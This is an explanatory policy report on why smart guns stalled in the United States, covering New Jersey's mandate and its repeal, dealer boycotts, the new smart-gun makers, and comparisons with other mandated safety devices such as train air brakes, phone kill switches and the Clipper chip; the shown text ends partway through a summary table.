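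Published test results for the iP1 conflicted, and its maker, Armatix, told buyers not to rely on it for self-defence. The National Institute of Justice's *Gun Safety Technology* describes a federal challenge to find out what the available smart guns could do, in which developers could submit their guns for testing. The challenge ended with no winners, and the institute cancelled the second and third stages. The lack of winners could mean that the guns were poor or that few developers had one ready to submit.

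Poor technology is a good reason for a maker to delay a launch or for a customer not to buy, but it is a less convincing reason to threaten a shopkeeper, since an unreliable $1,798 pistol should sell poorly even without threats. Lesley Stahl of CBS News asked NSSF's president, Steve Sanetti, why people who disliked smart guns could not simply choose not to buy them. He agreed that the market should decide.

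Smart-gun technology may also have looked immature in 2014 partly because no large company had been paying to develop it for a decade. *Technologies of Violence*, a 2025 article in the Texas Law Review, describes how FN Manufacturing built a working prototype with more than $2 million of federal money and stopped when the grants ended in 2006. Donald Sebastian of NJIT told WHYY that his team had expected gunmakers to take its recognition system and finish developing it, but none did.

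### Police officers did not want it either

Police officers have an unusually strong reason to want a gun lock that recognises its user. Parloff cites FBI figures showing that 33 officers were murdered with their own weapons between 2004 and 2013. Yet the legislature exempted police from the 2002 law, and MPR News reported in June 2014 that no law enforcement agency had agreed to use smart guns.

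The federal government could have become the first big customer for smart guns without forcing them on civilians. In the White House's *Memorandum Promoting Smart Gun Technology* (2016), President Obama told the Departments of Defense, Justice and Homeland Security to support research and produce a strategy for getting the technology into use. Nextgov's *Justice Department issues 'smart gun' specs* (2016) noted that the federal government was the country's largest single buyer of firearms, and that the memorandum asked it to consider requesting smart guns when buying weapons.

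In November 2016 the departments' working group published the National Institute of Justice's *Baseline Specifications for Law Enforcement Service Pistols with Security Technology*, a list of what police would need from such a gun. The pistol had to fire 9 mm or .40-calibre ammunition and hold at least 14 rounds. The iP1, a ten-shot .22, would have failed both requirements. Any ring or wristband that unlocked the pistol counted as part of it. The institute took most of the requirements from recent federal purchases and thought current pistols could meet them, except those on the security technology.

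Makers could now design a gun to the government's specifications, but the institute said that the document was "not a procurement action" and that meeting the specifications would not oblige the government to award a contract. When it released the draft, it had also told agencies that none would have to adopt the technology, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Comments Sought on Smart Gun Specifications* (2016).

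This is fairly strong evidence of distrust, because police agencies needed the lock and had large budgets and no mandate to resent. It is weaker evidence about whether a home buyer with small children would have accepted a less reliable gun. Police reluctance also left the technology without an obvious group to try it first. NRA-ILA had used the police exemption against the 2002 bill. In 2017, when a gun-control campaigner proposed that police adopt smart guns before the public did, the NRA's magazine, America's 1st Freedom, objected to that too, in *New York Daily News Wants Cops To Be "Smart" Gun's Guinea Pigs*. Both objections make sense if the guns are unreliable. But Sebastian thought police and military use was the way to prove them reliable.

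### Would anyone have bought one?

The two best-known surveys disagree widely. *Technologies of Violence* reports that NSSF, the gunmakers' trade association, found in 2013 that only 14% of Americans would be willing to buy a smart gun, while the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health found in 2016 that 59% would, including four in ten gun owners. NSSF accused the Hopkins team of having a gun-control agenda, and the Hopkins team pointed out that NSSF had paid for the 2013 survey. Respondents didn't have to buy anything, so Armatix could not tell even from the higher figure how many people would pay $1,798 for a .22.

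The article argues that a maker needed only a profitable share of a $10 billion industry. One per cent would be $100 million a year, or about 56,000 pistols at Armatix's price. That would be plenty for a small company, if it could raise the money to reach those sales. Many investors avoid firearms, and venture capitalists generally prefer software to hardware. One called smart guns "uninvestable". Ron Conway, an early investor in Google and Facebook, disagreed and told CBS News that he had funded at least 15 inventors.

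iGun Technology provides the cleanest case of weak demand. Its founder, Jonathan Mossberg, had left his family's gunmaking business and developed a shotgun that worked with a ring. The company built 50 of them between 1998 and 2000. People in its focus group kept telling him they did not want a circuit board in their gun, and he concluded that there was some market but not enough. New Jersey's bill covered only handguns, so a shotgun could not have triggered the ban, and Mossberg did not mention a boycott. He stopped anyway. By 2015 he had revived the project because he thought smartphones had taught people to trust electronics.

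### Smith & Wesson and the fear of boycotts

Smith & Wesson's experience gave other gunmakers a reason to avoid smart guns two years before New Jersey enacted its law. By 2000, more than 30 cities and other local governments had sued gunmakers over the costs of gun violence, and the Clinton administration was threatening to join them. In March 2000, Smith & Wesson signed an agreement with the White House that required it, among other reforms, to spend 2% of its annual revenue on technology that recognises authorised users and to put that technology in all new models within 36 months.

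NSSF accused the company of betraying its customers and the industry, and gun groups called for a boycott. Parloff writes that sales then fell sharply, two factories shut temporarily, and the company laid off 125 of the 725 workers at its Springfield plant. It soon began to back away from the agreement, which collapsed after George W. Bush won the presidency. Tomkins, the company's British owner, had bought it for $112 million in 1987 and sold it in May 2001 for $15 million plus the assumption of debt.

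Colt had already faced a milder backlash. It was developing a pistol that worked with a radio wristband when an NRA affiliate in New Jersey accused it of siding with "the antigunners" and called for a boycott. The affiliate backed down, but one major dealer's sales of Colt products fell by 20%, or $1.5 million. Colt shelved the pistol. Donald Zilkha, the investor who ran the company, recalled the reasons as cost, the firm's small size and limited enthusiasm from both sides of the gun debate.

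These boycotts came before the 2002 law passed, though *Technologies of Violence* presents them as part of the backlash to its passage. Even so, they do not show that makers would have suffered in the same way without any threat of a mandate. Weinberg had introduced her bill in 1997, and Colt's critics were already fighting it. Smith & Wesson had agreed to put the technology in every new model, which would have worked like a mandate for its customers, and the same agreement included reforms to how it sold guns. Nobody can tell how many people would have boycotted a company that only added one smart gun to its catalogue.

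Large gunmakers also worried about lawsuits, whatever New Jersey did. Keane said that if a company put the lock on one model, lawyers for accident victims would argue that its other models were defective without it. NSSF (2016) also raised product liability in a statement against mandates. Federal law protects gunmakers from many lawsuits, so the risk may have been smaller than Keane suggested. A company that sold only smart guns would not have faced this risk.

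### A model of the launch decision

Suppose that a maker launches a smart gun only if the profit it expects is greater than the cost of retaliation. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a large maker expects to earn $4 million from the gun and to lose $100 in profit for every customer who boycotts its other products. Without a mandate, 20,000 people would boycott it because they dislike the technology. The boycott would cost the maker $2 million, so it would still gain $2 million overall and would launch the gun.

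If this example includes a clause like New Jersey's, people who only want to keep ordinary handguns on sale also join the boycott. The number of boycotters rises to 80,000, and the cost of retaliation rises to $8 million.

The clause also offers the maker a reward. Stephen Teret of Johns Hopkins, who drafted a model law with three colleagues in 1996 and advised on New Jersey's bill, believed that such a law would assure makers of a viable market. Even if the ban would bring the first maker an extra $10 million from buyers with few alternatives, the maker could not count on that money, because the Attorney General might reject the gun or a court might strike down the ban. NRA-ILA's *N.J. Attorney General Rejects Brady Campaign Bid to Trigger Handgun Ban* (2014) argued that a ban set off by the iP1 would conflict with *District of Columbia v. Heller*, the 2008 Supreme Court ruling that protects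 an individual's right to own weapons in common use. If the maker puts the chance of collecting at 20%, the expected reward is only $2 million, which is too little to make the launch pay. The chance would have to exceed 40% for the launch to be profitable.

The table adds a clause that takes effect only when five makers have each delivered a smart gun. The first maker's launch worries some people but does not start the ban, so 30,000 people boycott that maker. The maker ignores the reward because four others would have to follow. The fifth maker would share the $10 million reward equally with the other four.

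| Situation | Expected profit | Cost of retaliation | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | $4 million | $2 million | Yes |
| One delivery starts the ban | $4 million + 20% of $10 million = $6 million | $8 million | No |
| Five makers needed: the first to launch | $4 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Five makers needed: the fifth to launch | $4 million + 20% of $2 million = $4.4 million | $8 million | No |

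With the higher threshold, up to four makers could sell smart guns before anyone faced the full boycott. The ban might still never begin, because the fifth maker would have the same reason not to sell as the first maker had under New Jersey's law. But customers could at least buy a smart gun, which was closer to what the legislature said it wanted.

The model has to change for Armatix, which had no range of ordinary handguns for Americans to boycott. Opponents could instead boycott its dealers, who did sell ordinary guns. Suppose a dealer expects to make $15,000 a year from the iP1 and $200,000 from everything else. If stocking the iP1 drives away a tenth of his other business, he loses $20,000 to gain $15,000, so he is better off refusing it even before he considers the threats to his life.

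Armatix approached one dealer at a time, so opponents had only one to deter. A single delivery by any of the country's thousands of dealers could trigger the clause, so opponents should have found it hard to block a launch through many dealers at once. If each willing dealer has a 90% chance of giving in, a launch through one dealer will fail 90% of the time, but a launch through ten on the same day would fail completely only about 35% of the time, if each decided independently. Each dealer would probably face less pressure too, since 2,000 phone calls spread over ten shops come to 200 each. Instead, Oak Tree's retreat showed other dealers what to expect, and after Raymond's, Armatix had to look for a third dealer when all of them had seen what happened to the first two.

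### Telling the causes apart

Each explanation changes a different number in the model. Bad technology or weak demand would reduce the $4 million. A boycott unrelated to the law would increase the $2 million, while the trigger clause would raise it to $8 million. If 50,000 people had been ready to boycott any smart gun, the maker would have stood to lose $5 million even without a mandate, and would still have stayed out. Shops would have had no smart guns in any of these cases, so their absence alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

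The clause is the best explanation for why two small shops in other states received so much abuse in 2014, because the people involved said so at the time. It cannot explain why iGun gave up on a shotgun. The law came too late to make Colt and Smith & Wesson retreat, but the bill and the federal agreement came early enough, so their retreat could reflect a fear of mandates, a dislike of smart guns in general, or both. Armatix's finances are also inconclusive. Fortune (2015) reported on its restructuring in May 2015, but the company had apparently lost €11 million in 2011 and €3 million in 2012, before it approached any American dealer.

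*Technologies of Violence* concludes that the law probably hindered smart guns but that it is "hard to know" how much. In its July 2025 report, the Maryland Handgun Roster Board wrote that the reasons large makers such as Colt and FN had stopped work were "not objectively known". Later in the report, it noted that activity had picked up around the time New Jersey repealed its mandate, and took this as evidence that the mandate had held the technology back. The timing also fits Mossberg's explanation, since by 2019 millions of Americans had spent years unlocking their phones with a fingerprint or a face.

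## Did a market form after the mandate was softened?

A small market formed. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board counted three smart guns on sale in the United States in June 2026, and all seem to have gone on sale after New Jersey repealed its ban on ordinary handguns. But there is no public sign that any maker has asked New Jersey to approve one, so the milder duty that replaced the ban has probably never applied to any shop.

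### A duty to stock one smart gun

*NJ S101* (2019) repealed the ban and created a seven-member Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission. Three seats belong to the Attorney General, the head of the State Police and the Commissioner of Health, or their delegates. The governor appoints a paediatrician, someone from the gun trade or a gun-rights group, someone from a group that campaigns against gun violence, and a specialist in radio or biometric technology. The commission sets performance standards and keeps a public roster of the smart guns it has approved.

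Once the first gun is on the roster, every licensed gun shop in the state has 60 days to start offering at least one approved model. The shop must display it where customers can tell it apart from ordinary handguns, with a sign explaining its features, and must take orders for any other model on the roster. A shop that sells its last one has 21 days to order another. The fine is up to $500 for a first offence and up to $1,000 for a second, and after a third the shop's licence can be suspended for six months. An earlier version of the bill would have let shops apply for an exemption and excused those that sell no handguns. The legislature cut both provisions, so even shops that sell only rifles would apparently have to stock an approved model.

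The legislature also relaxed the 2002 definition of a smart gun. Under New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Section 2C:58-2.8* (2023), the gun need only be "reasonably resistant" to being fired by anyone other than an authorised user. The new wording also refers to any separate object the user needs to fire the gun, which suggests that a ring or watch is acceptable. The previously rejected Armatix iP1 might pass under this definition.

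The biggest change was that deliveries to dealers no longer trigger the mandate. Under New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Section 2C:58-2.9* (2023), someone has to apply to the commission and pay for an independent laboratory or the State Police to test the gun. The commission must then vote within 45 days of receiving the test report. A maker that never applies can sell its gun everywhere, including in New Jersey, where shops may sell unlisted smart guns if they don't claim that the commission has approved them.

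### The commission's slow start

Governor Phil Murphy had until August 2020, six months after the law took effect, to choose the public members. He named them on 15 April 2021, in *Governor Murphy Announces Appointments to Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission* (2021). The pandemic may explain some of the delay. The technology seat went to Timmy Oh, whose start-up made biometric and radio-controlled storage devices for guns. Robert Nixon, who handled government affairs for a police officers' association, presumably took the seat for the gun trade or gun-rights groups, though the announcement mentioned no link to either.

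The commission began meeting in January 2022 and met a dozen times in the next year or so, but few members seem to have attended regularly. According to the Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission's *Public Session Meeting Minutes* (2023), the members present on 23 June 2023 had trouble approving the minutes of those earlier meetings because no more than three of them had been at any one meeting. At the June meeting, which no member of the public attended, they adopted the performance standards, about five months after the legal deadline.

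The Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission's *Performance Standards and Qualifying Criteria Resolution* (2023) sets nine conditions. The first three come from the statute: the gun must reasonably resist unauthorised users, its lock must be a permanent part of the design, and the lock must not be easy to deactivate. The gun must also not go off when mishandled, and firing it must not deform it or wear it out. The rest cover compliance with other laws, honest packaging, the maker's licences and who may apply.

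None of the nine standards requires the gun to fire when its owner pulls the trigger. A pistol that rejected its owner half the time could qualify on paper. The legislature had told the commission to apply any reliability standards in general use for ordinary handguns, but the commission found only one relevant industry standard, which covers mishandling. Kopel had predicted this gap in the 2002 law. The New Jersey Attorney General announced that makers would have to show "reliable personalization technology", which goes further than the standards. The commission could still set a maximum false rejection rate in its testing rules, which it planned to write next along with an application process.

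Margot Hirsch, whose Smart Tech Challenges Foundation supports gun-safety technology, had complained to The Trace a month earlier that the commission was setting standards without any true experts. Oh's appointment counts against her complaint, but the roll call for the June meeting lists him as neither present nor absent.

In April 2025, nearly two years after adopting the standards, the commission was still "creating a process" for listing guns on its roster, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission (PHAC)*. No listing has come to light since, so the roster is probably still empty in late 2026, but this is unconfirmed.

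### Could New Jersey list a gun without the maker's consent?

The statute allows a "manufacturer or other entity" to apply, but does not address whether the commission may list a gun if nobody has applied. When The Trace asked about this in May 2023, the Attorney General's spokesperson only repeated the statute. Weinberg, who had sponsored both laws, said she was unsure.

The commission settled part of the question the next month. Its ninth standard requires an application to come from the manufacturer or its authorised distributor or dealer, or to have the consent of one of them. A gun-control group therefore can't buy a smart gun and submit it without that consent. But the wording seems to let an authorised dealer apply against the maker's wishes, so the maker doesn't have a full veto. This matters mainly to companies that rely on shops, rather than those that sell only through their own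 websites.

The commission wrote this rule and could presumably change it. A disappointed applicant might also argue in court that the rule is narrower than the words "other entity" in the statute. The commission would find it harder to list a gun with no applicant, since the statute describes testing only as something an applicant requests and pays for.

### Three guns from three small companies

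Biofire was the first of the new companies to deliver. Its founder, Kai Kloepfer, unveiled the pistol in April 2023 and began taking pre-orders. The company shipped its first guns to customers in August 2024, according to Smoking Gun's *Biofire Ships First Smart Guns to Customers* (2024). Maryland approved the gun that December. Massachusetts added it to its list on 14 February 2025, according to the state Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Approved Handgun Roster* (2026). That list also includes the Armatix iP1, which no longer appears to be on the market, so a listing doesn't show that shops sell the gun.

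In *Guest Testimony of Kai Kloepfer*, Kloepfer (2025) told a Massachusetts commission that the pistol was approved for sale in all 50 states and that Biofire had received thousands of pre-order deposits. He described 2024 as a year of testing and "limited beta production", with full production to follow in 2025.

Free State Firearms, a Kansas company formerly called SmartGunz, began selling a pistol that works with a radio ring in November 2024, through a single Kansas shop. The third company, Lodestar, presented a smart pistol to investors in January 2022 and expected to start selling that year, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Smart guns finally arriving in U.S., seeking to shake up firearms market* (2022). By July 2025 there had been so little news of Lodestar that the Maryland Handgun Roster Board thought it might have stopped work. In March 2026 the company launched a different model,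 the LNK9. Maryland's board approved it unanimously in June, according to minutes filed with the Maryland State Police's *Presiding Officer's Written Statement for Closing a Meeting*.

| Gun | How it identifies the user | First sales or launch | Price | Published sales evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biofire Smart Gun | Fingerprint or face | First shipped August 2024 | From $1,499 | "Thousands" of pre-order deposits |
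| Free State Firearms Sentry | Radio ring | On sale November 2024 | $3,495 | None |
| Lodestar LNK9 | Fingerprint or PIN | Launched March 2026 | $979.99 | None |

Nobody has published a count of how many smart guns Americans have bought. Biometric Update's *Lodestar launches biometric 9mm handgun into skeptical market* puts 1% of the handgun market at about 82,000 guns a year, based on the 8.1 million handguns that NSSF counted as available in 2023. Biofire took thousands of deposits over two years, and not all of them are completed sales. Even 8,000 sales in one year would be 0.1% of the handgun market. As of July 2025, no major gunmaker had announced plans to enter the smart-gun market.

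Price is one reason to expect slow growth. Kloepfer said that a smart gun costs four times as much to make as an ordinary one. Biometric Update also cites a Johns Hopkins survey in which 79% of gun owners supported dealers offering both smart and ordinary guns, but only 18% said they were likely to buy a smart gun given the extra cost. Seven in ten doubted that a smart gun would work when needed. Lodestar's lower price may help with the cost, but not with doubts about reliability.

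The hostility seems milder than in 2014, when Raymond received death threats over the iP1. In *LNK9*, Women's Outdoor News, a website that Lodestar had engaged to promote the gun, describes hateful comments and the loss of a few hundred followers. Part of the reason for the milder response may be that Biofire took orders through its own website, so opponents had no shopkeeper to frighten into dropping the product.

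### Why Biofire refuses to apply

Kloepfer told The Trace in 2023 that "there is not a world where Biofire will be applying for inclusion" on New Jersey's roster. In 2025 he told the Massachusetts commission that his company still had not applied and would not. He said the stocking requirement would burden dealers, whose goodwill Biofire needed, and would let people use his gun as a political weapon. Weinberg thought makers should care more about building a good product than about whether shops had to sell it.

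The duty would bring Biofire little business. New Jersey has more than 300 gun shops. If each bought one pistol at the full price of $1,499, they would spend about $450,000, less than 1% of the $50 million that Biofire had raised by 2025. The company would also have had trouble filling the orders, because in 2023 it was years away from supplying shops. For these few sales, it would risk angering dealers across the country and customers who already suspected that smart guns were a step towards a ban.

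Kloepfer opposed stronger mandates too, although he acknowledged that a law requiring smart guns would give his company a monopoly until others caught up. Teret, the adviser on the 2002 law, had expected a guaranteed market to attract makers like him. Kloepfer had a business reason to oppose mandates, since doing so reassures the people most likely to buy his gun, and he apparently thought this was worth more to him than the monopoly.

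He asked for tax credits and rebates instead. In its *Final Report* (2025), the Massachusetts Special Legislative Commission on Emerging Firearm Technology recommended a five-year sales-tax exemption for smart guns by ten votes to two, with one abstention. The member appointed by NSSF voted for the exemption but against a version that would have required buyers to trade in an ordinary gun. One member's votes are weak evidence, but they suggest that the industry can accept help for smart guns when nobody has to give up an ordinary gun.

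### How much can the timing prove?

The sequence looks like a natural before-and-after test of the ban. During the 17 years it was in place, no smart gun became established on the American market. Biofire shipped its first guns four and a half years after the repeal took effect, and two competitors had joined it by 2026. Kloepfer says the ban had held the market back by antagonising gun owners and frightening off investors.

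However, Kloepfer founded Biofire in 2016, when the ban was still law. Lodestar was four years old in January 2022, so it also started before the repeal. The ban did not stop either company from beginning work. This is consistent with the trigger clause, which depended on delivery, not research. Kloepfer also says Biofire needed more than seven years to develop its gun. Counting from 2016, the gun would have been ready at about the same time even if New Jersey had never passed a law.

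Investment is just as hard to interpret. Trae Stephens of the venture capital firm Founders Fund had called smart guns "uninvestable" before changing his mind. In Biometric Update's *Biometric smart gun maker raises 14 million and plans hiring spree*, he credits Biofire's team. The repeal may also have reassured investors, but fingerprint and face sensors had become far more familiar by then. There is no unaffected state for comparison, because the old trigger clause covered the whole country.

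Comparing Biofire's actions in different states avoids some of these problems. It obtained listings in California, Maryland and Massachusetts but refused to seek one in New Jersey. The gun, the sensors and the investors were the same, but only New Jersey's listing would have imposed a duty on every gun shop. The comparison isn't perfect, because Biofire needed the other listings to sell in those states and could do without New Jersey's. Still, its refusal is good evidence that even a mild duty can deter a company from taking the step that triggers it. In 2002 that step was selling the gun at all, but since 2019 it has been filing an application, so Biofire could avoid triggering the duty and still sell its gun.

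## Which other required safety devices took hold, and which failed?

New Jersey's law combined an unfinished product, a trigger clause that punished the first sale and a lock that might fail its owner. One case can't show which of these mattered most, but six others help to separate their effects. The air brake on American trains and the anti-theft lock on smartphones took hold. Two other devices failed within a few years: an ignition interlock that kept 1974 cars from starting until the people in front had buckled up, and the Clipper chip, an encryption chip whose keys the US government held. The last two cases, a Californian rule on pistols and a federal rule on drunk driving, have not yet led to any device reaching users.

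### Train brakes, 1893

Brakemen used to stop American freight trains by running along the roofs of the cars and turning a hand brake on each one. George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869 that let the engineer brake the whole train from the locomotive. But freight cars passed from one company's line to another's, and a car without an air pipe cut off the air brakes on every car behind it. So a railway gained little from fitting air brakes to its own freight cars unless other railways did the same.

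In March 1893 U.S. President Benjamin Harrison signed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*. From 1 January 1898, it required every train in interstate traffic to have enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control the train's speed without brakemen using the hand brakes. A railway owed $100 for each violation.

Two other sections gave railways reasons to comply even if no one prosecuted them. One let a company that had fitted enough of its own cars refuse unequipped cars from other lines, so a company that was slow to fit its cars risked losing traffic. Under the other, a company whose illegal equipment injured a worker could no longer argue that he had accepted the risk by staying in the job.

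The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, had the power to extend the deadline. The Federal Railroad Administration says the law took full effect in 1900 and explains that railways in hard times could not afford to withdraw their unequipped cars. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) attributes the delay to the industry's political power. Both may be right, but the extension changed only the date. In 1903 Congress set a minimum of half the cars in each train, and the commission later raised it to 85%. Justia's *1994 U.S. Code* (1994) records that Congress repealed the 1893 section in 1994 when it moved the duty to another part of the federal code.

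It is hard to say how many lives the brakes saved, because the same act required automatic couplers, which spared workers from standing between the cars. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites the act as evidence that legal duties to be able to stop a machine are older than people in the AI debate assume. The brake was an override, though one used by the person already driving the train.

### Smartphone locks, 2014

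The California Legislature's *SB 962* (2014) required smartphones made on or after 1 July 2015 and sold in the state to include a lock that could disable a stolen phone's essential features once the owner sent the signal. According to the California Legislature's (2014) committee analysis, the lock had to survive a hard reset, which wipes the phone, and stop anyone but an authorised user from reactivating the phone on a network. Only the owner, or someone the owner had chosen, could turn the lock off, according to Justia's *2017 California Code* (2017). Owners could opt out at any time, and the legislature exempted older models that makers could not reasonably re-engineer.

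Apple had already introduced its Activation Lock in September 2013. In 2014 Apple, Google, Samsung and the main phone networks promised their trade association to add such a lock by July 2015, Digital Trends reported. Several of these companies had opposed California's bill to require one but dropped their opposition, according to eWeek. The law's main effect was to have the lock on by default unless owners opted out. Previously, owners had to find the lock and turn it on. Major phone makers applied California's requirement nationwide, FindLaw reported.

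The best evidence that the lock worked comes from New York. In the first five months of 2014, thefts of iPhones there fell by 17% while thefts of Samsung phones, which had no such lock until April, rose by 51%, according to figures that MacSurfer reproduces. Because Samsung thefts rose in the same city, a general fall in crime can't explain the drop in iPhone thefts. But the figures came from a coalition that was campaigning for the locks, and some of the rise may only mean that more New Yorkers were carrying Samsungs.

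Other figures are less informative. Consumer Reports estimated that phone thefts nationwide fell from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014, eWeek reported, but that was before California's requirement took effect. In San Francisco, phone robberies fell by 22% between 2015 and 2016, according to ABC7 News' *Smartphone theft down in San Francisco thanks to recent state law* (2017), but larceny of all kinds also fell, by 8%. A Wall Street Journal review, summarised by Commsrisk, found a drop in some cities but not in others. The lock probably did deter thieves, but companies that started installing it before they had to deserve most of the credit.

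### The seat-belt interlock, 1973

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted cars to protect people automatically, mainly with air bags. Because this would take longer than planned, the agency required an ignition interlock as a stopgap. From 15 August 1973, new 1974-model cars would start only if the driver was seated and the front belts were latched or pulled out more than four inches.

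The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one study that NHTSA had funded before requiring seat-belt interlocks, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, about 50% in cars with a buzzer and light, and 56% in cars with the interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each of these two groups said they would disconnect the system if the car were their own.

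In private cars, the interlock raised belt use much more than buzzers did. A 1975 survey at 138 sites found that 59% of drivers of 1974 cars wore a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and light. NHTSA's own survey of 19 cities found 67% and 28%. These are large effects for a safety device, but the other 41% of drivers of 1974 cars in the 1975 survey had disconnected the interlock, got around it another way or unbuckled after starting the engine. Belt use fell over time as more people disconnected the interlock.

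Congress had already barred NHTSA in 1974 from requiring either the interlock or a continuous buzzer, so the agency instead required a reminder lasting four to eight seconds. In a later test with rental cars, 13.1% of drivers with that reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers without one.

The interlock burdened people constantly. About seven in ten drivers of 1973 cars did not wear belts, so most people could not start a 1974 car without changing their habits. The interlock also stopped an unbelted driver from idling the engine or moving the car a few feet. Drivers hated it for blocking them in these ways, and in most cases it was working as NHTSA intended.

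The ban on requiring seat belt interlocks has lasted, though carmakers may still offer them. General Motors put one in some 2015 cars for company fleets, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. The device kept an unbelted driver from shifting into gear, but only for 30 seconds.

### The Clipper chip, 1993

In April 1993, the White House announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. Investigators with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves and decrypt it. To make this possible, each call carried a block of data that identified the chip and contained the call's key in encrypted form.

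The Clipper chip is relevant here because government agencies held copies of its encryption keys, but private buyers were never required to use it. The government hoped to create a market by buying Clipper phones and by letting companies export them while it restricted exports of other strong encryption. AT&T had a secure telephone ready to use the chip.

Few people bought a Clipper phone. Civil-liberties groups and technology companies opposed the scheme, foreign customers had little reason to choose a phone that the US government could unlock, and free encryption software was already available. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the encryption and defeat the government's access. The receiving chip checked the data block that investigators needed with only a 16-bit checksum, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. A computer could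 try random blocks until one passed, and the call would go through with a block that was useless to investigators. By 1996 the government had given up on Clipper and was promoting other ways to hold keys.

Ordinary callers would never have noticed the government's access through the Clipper chip. The case shows that people may reject a device if they distrust whoever controls it, even if it doesn't inconvenience them in daily use. Of the six cases, it is the most similar to current proposals to build controls into AI chips.

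### Microstamping, 2007 and 2023

A microstamping pistol has a tiny code engraved on its firing pin. The pin stamps this code on each cartridge case, so police who find a case at a crime scene can trace the gun. Microstamping does not stop anyone from firing the pistol or let anyone disable it.

California's 2007 law required microstamping on new models of semi-automatic pistol once the state had certified that more than one maker could use the technology free of patent restrictions. To keep that condition from being met, the Calguns Foundation, a gun-rights group, paid $555 in 2012 to stop the inventor's patent from lapsing. The state certified the technology in May 2013, but makers didn't build the pistols. Models already on California's roster could stay on sale without microstamping, so makers kept selling those and left their newer designs off the Californian market. In March 2023 a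 federal judge blocked the requirement under the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms. *Technologies of Violence* warns that the Supreme Court's historical approach to that amendment may also limit other laws requiring new safety technology.

California replaced the rule in September 2023. The California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping* sets out the new sequence:

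1. The department decides whether microstamping works. It found in July 2025 that it does.
2. It licenses companies to make the components and, by July 2026, had to give grants or contracts to at least one of them to supply the parts at a reasonable cost.
3. By July 2027 it must decide whether the components are available at reasonable prices, and whether buyers can readily choose among microstamping pistols.
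4. If it makes the required finding of availability, dealers may sell semi-automatic pistols made or delivered to them from January 2028 only if someone has certified that the guns microstamp.

The gun industry disputes the first finding. According to Smoking Gun, which supports the technology, NSSF has repeatedly said microstamping is not "ready for prime time". But gunmakers can no longer delay the rule just by not building microstamping pistols, because a gunsmith or dealer can install the part.

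### Impaired-driving prevention, 2021

In November 2021 Congress gave the Secretary of Transportation three years to issue a rule requiring new cars to have a system that can detect an impaired driver and "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". The system has to be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean it works without any action by the people in the car. It may monitor how someone is driving, measure blood alcohol, or both.

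The deadline passed in November 2024 without a rule. The law allows up to three more years if no standard can meet the usual legal tests for car-safety rules, but NHTSA must explain the delay to Congress every year during that time. As of late October 2026, it had still not formally proposed a rule, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the mandate.

Supporters and NHTSA disagree about whether passive technology for detecting drunk drivers exists. The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026), from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), states that it "already exists today". NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) reports that no car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. Some state governments are testing cars with breath sensors, but these are "directed" and not yet passive. MADD is right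 that working devices can detect alcohol, but they are not yet the product Congress described.

Accuracy is a serious obstacle because so few trips involve a drunk driver. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, and NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or roughly one trip in 1,800. A detection system that was right 99.9% of the time for sober and impaired drivers alike would catch nearly all of the impaired trips, but it would also wrongly stop about 227 million sober ones, so almost two-thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober. Someone who makes 1,000 sober trips a year could expect about one wrongful stop. Limiting wrongful stops to one for every ten correct ones would require an error rate of no more than about one in 18,000 sober trips.

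NHTSA gives a lower estimate of the errors at 99.9% accuracy, "millions to tens of millions" a year including missed drunk drivers, but does not show its calculation. It knows of no technology that claims to come close to that accuracy. It also has to decide what a car should do if it detects an impaired driver while on the road, since stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

The possible benefit is also large. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes involving a driver over the limit, and MADD (2026) cites an insurance-industry estimate that the law would eventually save more than 10,000 lives a year. The system would have to prevent about four-fifths of those deaths to reach that figure.

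Opponents call the device a "kill switch". The Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (2026) claims that it would let the government disable cars remotely. Hughes (2026) rejects this claim in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*. The statute supports him, because its definition describes a car that monitors its own driver and does not require remote access. However, NHTSA lists cybersecurity and privacy among the problems it has yet to solve, so there is some basis for concern about outside access.

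The House of Representatives voted 229 to 201 in November 2023 against blocking funding for the rule, according to Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *Hageman Fights Law That Mandates Government-Controlled 'Kill Switch' In All Cars* (2023). Ratchet+Wrench's *Effort to Stop Kill Switch Technology in Vehicles Fails in U.S. House* reports that the House rejected another attempt in January 2026, by 268 votes to 164, with 57 Republicans voting to keep the funding. But in June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 to approve a spending bill that would block the funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026), though that vote did not itself change the law.

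### The six cases side by side

| Case | Who had to fit what | Working product beforehand? | What started the duty | Who could trigger the device | Burden on ordinary users | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train brakes, 1893 | Railways: brakes under the engineer's control | Yes, since 1869 | Fixed date: 1898, in full effect from 1900 | The engineer | Cost of refitting; little in daily use | Standard equipment, still required |
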